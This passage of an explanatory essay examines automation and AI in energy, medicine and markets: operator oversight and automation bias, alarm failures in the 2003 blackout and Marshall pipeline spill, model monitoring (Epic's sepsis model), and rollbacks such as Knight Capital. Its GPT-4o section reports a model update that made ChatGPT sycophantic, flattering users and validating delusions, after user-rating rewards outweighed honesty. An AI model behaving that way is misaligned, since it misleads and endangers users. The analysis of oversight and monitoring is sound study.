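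Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the contracts by telling staff that the world could not stop producing oil immediately and that more productive oil companies could contribute to the energy transition, according to reddmonitor's *Microsoft won’t save the planet*. Those companies could also spend the extra profit on more wells, and productivity figures don't show which they chose. Sustainable Times' *Ex-Microsoft Employees Warn of AI’s Role in Accelerating Fossil Fuel Growth* reports that Microsoft now restricts its oil work to companies with public net-zero pledges for 2050. A pledge that covers only a company's own operations would leave out the fuel its customers burn, which accounts for 400 of the 480 kg in the example.

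### Whose side effect it is

When an engineer tells an optimiser to maximise a field's production, the higher output is intended. Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables* extends this point to suppliers, arguing that technology companies sell oil producers tools designed specifically to speed up production. For both engineers and suppliers, the resulting emissions are a foreseeable side effect of the higher output they intend.

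Other software raises output even though companies buy it for a different purpose. A company may buy a maintenance model to prevent accidents and then find that lower repair costs keep an old field open for another year. The fall in the oil price is unintended in a stronger sense, since no producer wants it. Each producer adopts the software to earn more per barrel, but if all of them do, the price falls by 6% and buyers get much of the gain.

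A government with a climate target may want the oil revenue but not the extra emissions. This conflict is easy to overlook because national emissions accounts assign leaks and fuel use on a platform to the country that produces the oil, but assign car exhaust to the country where the car is driven. An exporter can therefore report cleaner production while its additional oil raises emissions elsewhere.

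## Operators who must notice and correct errors

Control-room operators can't correct the extra emissions from cheaper oil, which build up over years, but they have minutes or hours to respond to an overloaded line or falling gas pressure. Companies usually count on them to notice the software's mistake and take over. Laws that require human oversight of AI are based on the same assumption. But automation changes the operator's job in ways that make both tasks harder.

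In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can leave operators poorly prepared to correct its failures. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automated plant for years may handle it like a beginner. They must also take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual.

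Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Before automation, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that.

Even highly motivated people cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if that alarm fails. People also cannot check a faster computer's decisions in real time. The learned cooling controller described earlier generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes. An operator could tell whether its choice looked reasonable, but not whether it was the best one.

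Bainbridge also worried that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills from manual work that their successors would never acquire. The dispatcher who keeps a 100 MW line near 85 MW has such a skill, learned from seeing forecasts fail.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. An operator may follow the system's wrong advice, or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Alarm fatigue is the slower or weaker response that develops when most alarms are false or unimportant. An operator who trusts a usually accurate forecast without checking it may also ignore an alarm that has usually been wrong.

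Accuracy scores can hide automation bias. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100, an operator working alone is right in 80, and their errors are independent. The operator alone would be right in eight of the ten cases the adviser gets wrong. An operator who always follows the advice is right in 90 cases, ten more than before, but catches none of the eight errors that the company was relying on a person to catch.

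Experiments can measure over-reliance on AI advice directly. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone security, compares each participant's decision before and after seeing the AI's output to identify people who abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people accepted advice more often as their trust rose, and over-reliance was greatest among those who rated their trust at 9 or 10. People with little trust more often rejected good advice. Neither experiment involved control-room staff.

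### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled while processing an alarm. According to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated, the last valid alarm came at 14:14. Nothing on the screens showed that the alarms had stopped, and the operators took the silence to mean that the grid was normal. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm for it.

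When the server running the alarms failed at 14:41, an automatic message alerted the company's computer staff. They restarted the system but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. The operators did not realise the alarms had failed until about 15:42. The task force concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the collapse. Nobody did so, and soon after 16:05 the failures spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario, affecting about 50 million people.

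A second tool was out of use at MISO, which monitored reliability across the region. Its state estimator, a program that combines measurements into a picture of the whole grid, normally ran every few minutes. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs to fix a data problem, then forgotten to switch them back on.

None of this software was AI, and the trees and weak planning also mattered. The case still applies to learned tools because a failed detector and a healthy grid can look identical on a screen. A regular test signal would help, since operators would notice when it stopped. For a learned detector, however, the signal would show only that the program was running, and it could continue after the model had become inaccurate.

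### The Marshall pipeline rupture

On 25 July 2010 an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pipe broke at 17:58, during the last stages of a planned shutdown, when the controllers in Edmonton expected the pressure to fall. The alarms worked, but the controllers and the company's leak-detection analyst attributed them to column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms when the pressure is low and disrupts the leak calculation.

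Staff held to this explanation through a change of shift and most of the next morning. The controllers restarted the line twice. Little oil reached the far end, which was consistent with a rupture, but staff took it as a sign that the vapour pocket was large and needed more oil to fill it. The two restarts pumped out 81% of the roughly 3.2 million litres that escaped. Residents had been phoning the emergency services about the smell since the previous evening, but Enbridge learned of the spill only at 11:17, more than 17 hours after the rupture, when a gas company employee called.

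Enbridge required staff to shut the line down if they could not resolve such a condition within ten minutes. The NTSB found that ignoring procedures had become normal in the control room.

The leak detection used flow and pressure calculations, not AI, but a learned system could easily repeat the mistake. If engineers trained it on past alarms that controllers had labelled "column separation", it would probably give the next similar-looking rupture the same label, and that label would make the controllers more confident in their diagnosis.

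### Why most leak alarms are false

Controllers who distrust leak alarms may be judging them correctly. Suppose a leak occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of leaks but gives a false alarm in 1% of the hours without a leak. Over a million hours, it would catch 99 of 100 leaks and give 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
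|---|---|---|
| Leak | 99 | 1 |
| No leak | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The chance that an alarm is real is

P(leak | alarm) = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

On one pipeline, this means a false alarm about every four days and a real leak about every 14 months. A controller who dismisses every alarm will be right 99% of the time, and may work for more than a year before dismissing a real leak.

It is a bad policy because the two errors have such different costs. If stopping the line costs C and ignoring a leak costs L, a stop pays when

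L > C / P(leak | alarm)

or about 102 times C. The NTSB put the clean-up at Marshall at more than $767 million. To avoid a loss that large, stopping for every alarm would pay even at $7.5 million a stop. Most leaks cost far less, though, and repeated stops and starts also strain the pipe, so the right response to an ordinary alarm is usually a quick check.

Improving the detector's catch rate barely helps, since even at 99.9% an alarm is real only 1% of the time. Cutting false alarms from 1% of hours to 0.1% raises that figure to 9%. Adding a second detector with the same accuracy helps more. When both sound, the chance of a leak is about 49%, and both still sound for 98% of leaks. But these figures hold only if the detectors' errors are independent, and two programs that read the same pressure sensors would probably both misread a vapour pocket. A phone call about a smell of oil is much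 better evidence because it doesn't depend on the sensors.

### Experiments with AI advice

Few experiments have involved working grid operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as still at an early stage. One of the first such tools in use, GridOptions, suggests plans for relieving congested lines, and operators decide what to do.

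The nearest detailed evidence comes from a simulated chemical plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed the results of 87. One group had a standard alarm system, and a second had one that prioritised critical alarms. A third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all of this and an AI adviser that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure for the situation. Each participant faced three faults.

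| Fault | Difficulty | Effect of adding the AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Failed pressure control in a tank | Low | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Failed nitrogen supply | Medium | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings |
| Failed cooling control, with a flood of alarms | High | More alarms acknowledged, no other significant difference |

The adviser did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three faults. It made people faster where they were already coping, but did not clearly help in the alarm flood, where they most needed it. With only 21 people in each of the two groups compared, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

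Reliance on the adviser is harder to judge from these results. For the easiest fault, participants with the adviser opened fewer written procedures, which saved time but also removed a check on the advice. The experiment cannot show how often participants would have followed wrong advice, because the scenarios tested only how they handled faults in the plant.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested an adviser on the same kind of simulator with 47 participants. The adviser combined an expert-built probability model with reinforcement learning. Participants with the adviser reported a lower workload and were more aware of the plant's condition. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system for nuclear plant emergencies. The system cut both errors and decision time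 by 25%.

Computer advice can also add to operators' work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. German train dispatchers have a similar problem with an automated assistant that shows its recommendations in a separate window. They must read each one and then find the trains involved in the main control system. According to *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025), dispatchers leave recommendations unused because of this, especially when many conflicts arise at once and stress is high. The developers plan to move the advice into the main display.

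### Missing records and New York's inventory

Operators learn whether to trust a tool by finding out afterwards when it was wrong, which requires a record of what it did. In October 2026 an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, but such reconstruction is technically difficult. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes the difficulty to models that can give different answers to the same input, and to their dependence on data, configurations and policies.

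If a forecasting tool underestimates the evening peak by 500 MW, an engineer looking for the cause needs the weather data the tool used, the model version and its settings, the number on the operator's screen and the operator's response. If the weather supplier overwrites its forecast every hour and the model retrains every night, the original weather data and model version will be gone by morning, and rerunning the tool may not reproduce the error. After the 2003 blackout, by contrast, investigators could use computer logs and recorded phone calls to establish when each line failed and what the operators knew.

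New York is starting by finding out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The first inventories were due within 60 days, and WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that companies must then file twice a year. Walton calls the order an audit, but the order opened an inquiry and contains no findings about particular companies. Walton also reports the regulators' concern about a "growing dependency". Commission staff described a failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure as a new category of risk.

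According to Utility Dive, the order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, this could cover a conventional dispatch optimiser that has run for decades. A broad definition seems sensible, because staff can lose skills when any program does the work for them. However, the commission cannot tell from an inventory whether staff have lost skills, and would need to see them do the work with the tool switched off.

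### Practice, explanations and fewer alarms

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If software saves 9% of a plant's energy compared with manual control, running it by hand for one hour in every eight reduces that saving by about one percentage point. Manual practice on a live power grid is riskier, so grid operators need simulators. After the 2003 blackout, NERC called for at least five days of emergency training and drills a year. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of set responses. The argument for practice is strong, but it depends on how skills fade, which the experiments with AI advisers did not test.

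Explanations are more popular with researchers, who seldom check whether they help. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, had tested their claims on people, according to Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*. An explanation can also be plausible and wrong, because many methods only estimate, after the fact, how the model reached its output. If such an explanation raises operators' trust without improving their judgement, it will make over-reliance worse.

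Research on self-driving cars had a better result. Researchers at MIT and the company Motional built a network that makes driving decisions using readable concepts, such as "close to a cyclist". Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* reports that these explanations helped both experts and lay people predict what the car would do, especially when its behaviour was counterintuitive. In one case the car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the cyclist concept had barely registered. The main planner was heading for a collision, and a separate backup system stopped the car. Similar explanations could show a grid operator when a tool recommends the right action for the wrong reason, though nobody has shown that this works in a control room.

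Some direct evidence supports reducing the number of alarms. In the simulated alarm flood, the group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group with the standard system. Amazu and colleagues describe the prioritised group's responses as slower, but for this fault they measured how long participants kept the temperature under control, so a longer time was better. The evidence is still modest, because the study made almost 100 statistical comparisons and about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

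Prioritising alarms also means deciding in advance which ones matter. At Marshall, a filter that suppressed leak alarms whenever pressure readings were consistent with column separation would have reduced the number of alarms but hidden the rupture from the controllers.

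## Monitoring deployed AI: evidence from medicine and chatbots

Alarms warn operators of trouble in the next few minutes, but not of a model that slowly gets worse over a year or one that never worked as well as its supplier reported. To find those problems, someone has to compare months of the model's predictions with what happened. Researchers have done this for hospital software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described a fault that its own tests missed.

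### Inputs, accuracy and outcomes

A company can monitor a model's inputs, its accuracy or its effect on real-world outcomes. Input monitoring compares incoming data with the training data, so it can reveal distribution shift. Accuracy monitoring compares predictions with what happened. Outcome monitoring measures what people wanted the software to improve, such as patient survival. For a demand forecast, the temperature readings are inputs, the error in megawatts measures accuracy, and the outcomes include the cost of reserves and the number of customers who lose power.

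Inputs and accuracy can both look normal while outcomes get worse. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients most likely to survive that long. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so patients who have them go untreated. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from patients who would have benefited.

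With invented numbers for 100 patients of each type, the records might look like this.

| | Before the model, everyone treated | After, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 45 | 25 |
| AUC of the model | 0.58 | 0.68 |

AUC, a common accuracy score, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Input monitoring detects no change here because the mix of patients stays the same. Although 20 more people die, the AUC rises because withholding treatment widens the gap that the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found such cases in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, where the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1, but they did not document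 one in a real hospital.

A different accuracy check, calibration, tests whether about 45% of the patients with a predicted survival of 45% survive. Here only 25% do, so the model would fail the check. Engineers who mistake this for ordinary drift will retrain the model on the new records. It will then predict 25% and pass the check, but the patients will still go without treatment. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding treatment.

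### Warnings that change the data

When a model's warnings lead to effective treatment, the model can look inaccurate because the treatment prevents the events it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have deteriorated, and treatment prevents 30 of those cases. The records would then show 10 correct warnings and 90 false ones, and a hospital that judged the model by them might switch off an effective model. Retraining on these records could be just as harmful, because the warning signs would usually appear harmless in the new training data. *Open questions and research gaps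 for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) warns that such updates can remove useful signals.

Predictive maintenance has the same problem. When a model flags a transformer and a crew replaces it, nobody finds out whether the old one would have failed, so Entergy Louisiana's count of prevented outages must be an estimate. Engineers could check part of that estimate by testing the removed transformers in a workshop, because the replacement would not affect the result.

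The more general remedy is a comparison group. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to work with or without the model. Such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The alternate-day trials of the learned chiller controller were much quicker because an energy meter showed each day's result. Where a trial is impractical, a record of how often staff followed the model's advice still helps. If they nearly always followed it and the predicted events then became rare, the model's accuracy may have fallen because the advice worked.

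### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic patient records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the researchers called the model's AUC of 0.63 substantially worse than Epic's own figure.

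The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), yet it sent alerts for 18% of patients, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. That works out at roughly 6,900 hospital stays with an alert to catch 843 cases, so about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

The researchers found the problem because they measured sepsis independently of the supplier. They used clinical criteria from public health bodies, whereas Epic's definition relied on billing codes. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The first version of Epic's tool also used antibiotics as an input, although doctors who prescribe antibiotics already suspect an infection. A pipeline leak detector would similarly look accurate if one of its inputs was the controller's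 decision to close a valve.

Detection was slow, with the results appearing in June 2021, about three years after the model's release and 20 months after the last patient in the data. The results also could not establish how well the model worked elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

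In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version sent the alerts, while the old one ran silently on the same patients.

| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
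|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, when catching 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The improvement is probably real, but the new version's alerts may have helped to confirm its predictions. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. The distortion was probably small, because the overall sepsis rate did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. A tool also becomes harder to test once staff rely on it. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

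Staff still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

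The study was not designed to show whether the new version saves lives, which is the outcome that matters most. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results revealed its weakness.

### How many hospitals check their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of US hospitals carried out for the federal government. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% had checked at least some models for accuracy, 74% had checked at least some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after introducing them. The shares that had done so for all or most of their models were lower, at 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for evaluation or monitoring after introduction.

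Those figures may be too high, because hospitals were describing their own practice and the survey had no question about what the checks had found. When asked about monitoring after introduction, 18% answered "don't know", although the questionnaire was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites lower figures for 2023, when 61% of hospitals evaluated accuracy locally and 44% assessed bias. It also reports that well-resourced health systems did more checking than rural hospitals and those serving poorer areas.

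Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and that the share using generative AI had more than doubled in a year. Their study covers only adoption, so it cannot show whether checks on these systems have kept up.

It may also be unclear who should do the checking. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter named four. Several groups can catch more errors than one, but each can assume that another is checking. An interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), found that drift was a common experience among interviewees. One had built a model that worked well for one group of patients and failed for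 others.

### Detecting drift

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) distinguishes dataset drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. A new laboratory instrument that gives slightly different readings causes dataset drift. New treatment guidelines can cause concept drift, because patients with the same readings now recover more often. In demand forecasting, a recalibrated temperature sensor would cause dataset drift, and a town replacing its gas boilers with heat pumps would cause concept drift. Input monitoring could miss the effect of the heat pumps because the weather data would look the same.

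A common tool for finding small, lasting changes is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. For a demand forecast, let zₜ be the error on day t divided by its usual standard deviation. The chart tracks

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. Take k = 0.5 and h = 5. If the forecast begins to miss by one standard deviation in the same direction every day, S grows by an average of 0.5 a day and the alarm comes after about ten days. With no change, a false alarm comes only about once in two and a half years, provided the errors are independent and normally distributed. One disastrously wrong day can set off the alarm at once, but by then the damage may be done.

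*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) lists many published methods for monitoring medical-imaging AI, including CUSUM charts and checks on whether the model's outputs have shifted, but finds few recent reports of monitoring in routine operation. Most of this evidence therefore shows that drift detectors can work, and much less of it shows how often they have protected patients.

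Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests checking a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days, which shortens the wait but measures something slightly different. An oil company could similarly track a pump's vibration instead of waiting three years to see when it fails. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) recommends watching for missing data, excessive alerts and frequent overrides by staff. Overrides are easy to count, and they show that people have noticed a possible problem even if accuracy scores haven't changed.

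### Changes approved in advance

Monitoring often leads to retraining, and retraining can introduce new errors. A US medical device maker normally needs new approval for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes together with the device. A change that follows the plan needs no new application, according to the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*. FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar that the plans are optional.

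The FDA set out what it expects of these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes to a device, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a model on new data, accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The device must keep its intended use, and the plan should specify whether updates are automatic, how often they will happen, and whether they will differ between hospitals.

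The manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance and tests each update on data not used in training. Under the 2024 guidance, it should compare each update with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original can reveal small losses that accumulate. If each update may be half a percentage point less accurate than the version before, ten updates could lower accuracy by five points without any of them failing the comparison with the previous version.

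If an update fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and FDA can seek its seizure or a court order. The U.S. Code also allows FDA to require notification when a device does not function as intended under its plan.

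These rules are much stronger on blocking a bad update than on withdrawing a device that has passed its tests and then causes harm. The pass criteria determine whether a new version can be released, but they do not by themselves set a level of harm at which the existing version must be withdrawn. The radiotherapy model would pass if the criteria covered only predictive accuracy. A useful plan for a grid forecast would therefore need to limit some outcome, such as the number of times operators ran short of reserves, as well as forecast error.

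### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this happened and why the company's checks did not stop it.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In a simplified version, the reward is

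R = r_main + w × r_users

A flattering answer might score 0.2 less than an honest one on the main signal but 0.5 more on user ratings. Training would then favour the honest answer if w, the weight on user ratings, is below 0.4 and the flattering one if w is above 0.4. A modest change in w can therefore reverse the behaviour.

Before release, the standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but their concern was mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's written rules for its models had a whole section against it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results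 than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to please people in the short term will do well on a test of whether people are pleased. Similarly, in the two-storey house, a monitor that read only the lower floor's meter would have missed the upper floor's higher bill.

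The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

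It took days to detect the fault in ChatGPT and years to detect the one in the sepsis model, largely because so many ChatGPT users could see the fault for themselves. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 had complained, the company would have received 5,000 complaints. When the sepsis software misses a case, the patient cannot know that an alert should have sounded.

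OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It also promised to announce small updates, since it had not expected this one to be noticeable. The new tests will catch the same fault if it returns, but the promise to act on testers' doubts is more useful for faults that nobody has thought to measure.

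### What energy operators can observe

Grid frequency is an excellent independent measure for power grid operators because a software supplier cannot redefine it and neighbouring operators can measure it too. This helped in the Dutch case, where other European operators complained to TenneT about the swings. But frequency does not reveal a smaller safety margin on a line, and if an operator reroutes power in time, the records show no overload.

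Gas operators can measure pressure directly, but the worst outcome may occur in someone else's network. Oil companies know their total daily output but have much less data on individual wells and the long-term condition of the reservoir.

A company can run new software on some buildings, pumps or car chargers and compare them with others running the old software. The two groups have to be physically separate. If half the chargers on a street follow a new schedule and overload the transformer, all the homes lose power, so comparing the two halves shows no difference. A national grid operator has no second grid with the same weather and customers for comparison. It can alternate between methods over time, but energy storage carries the effects of one period into the next, and traders may change their behaviour when they notice the switch.

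Complaints can reveal harms that customers notice, such as a cold room, a power cut or the smell of oil. The complaints also have to reach the control room, which the residents' calls at Marshall did not. Customers cannot detect a 1 GW swing, a price that is 2% too high or a pipeline with two hours of spare gas instead of ten, so operators have to measure those effects.

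## Stopping and reversing automation: evidence from stock markets and cloud software

When monitoring reveals a fault, someone has to stop the software and limit the damage, usually by rolling back to an earlier version or a simpler method of control. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day, but a rollback can also come too late or make things worse. The best records of this come from stock markets and cloud computing, where regulators and companies have published detailed timelines. Only one of the six failures described here is known to have involved a learning model, and the fault was in a file the model used as input.

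### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. Knight then lost more than $460 million, which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced to a mistake on one server (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

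The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and triggered Power Peg to stop, but did not retest the function. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, it ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' requests.

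In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the flag kept arriving and activated Power Peg on those servers too. The old code was safe only if no order carried the flag, so restoring it without removing the flag spread the fault.

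Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From 08:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit of even $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. With that limit, Knight would have lost about $7 million, if losses grew in line with the positions.

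Knight had installed the new code in stages from 27 July. But the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so Knight could not see during those stages how the servers would handle the programme's orders.

### The Flash Crash

US share prices collapsed on 6 May 2010 without any program needing to malfunction. An investment firm was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm was set to account for 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of the price or its own effect on the market. High-speed traders raised the volume by passing many of the contracts back and forth, so the algorithm sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

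According to the official report's figures for the fall, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes. Over the same period, according to the same figures, all longer-term investors together sold 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Share indices already down more than 4% fell by another 5% to 6% within minutes, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

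At 14:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The software does this when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price outside a permitted range (IFM, 2011). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover.

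The selling algorithm kept running until 14:51, when prices were already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If the pause helped, it did so without anyone finding or stopping the program. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to supply the missing buy orders. The official report, in a passage reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), says much the same and adds that a pause lets algorithms reset. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

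The pause covered only the futures. Individual shares had a separate shortage of buyers from about 14:45, and some traded for as little as a cent. Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the earlier market price, but someone who had sold at 55% below that price had to accept the loss.

### Trading limits and shut-off functions

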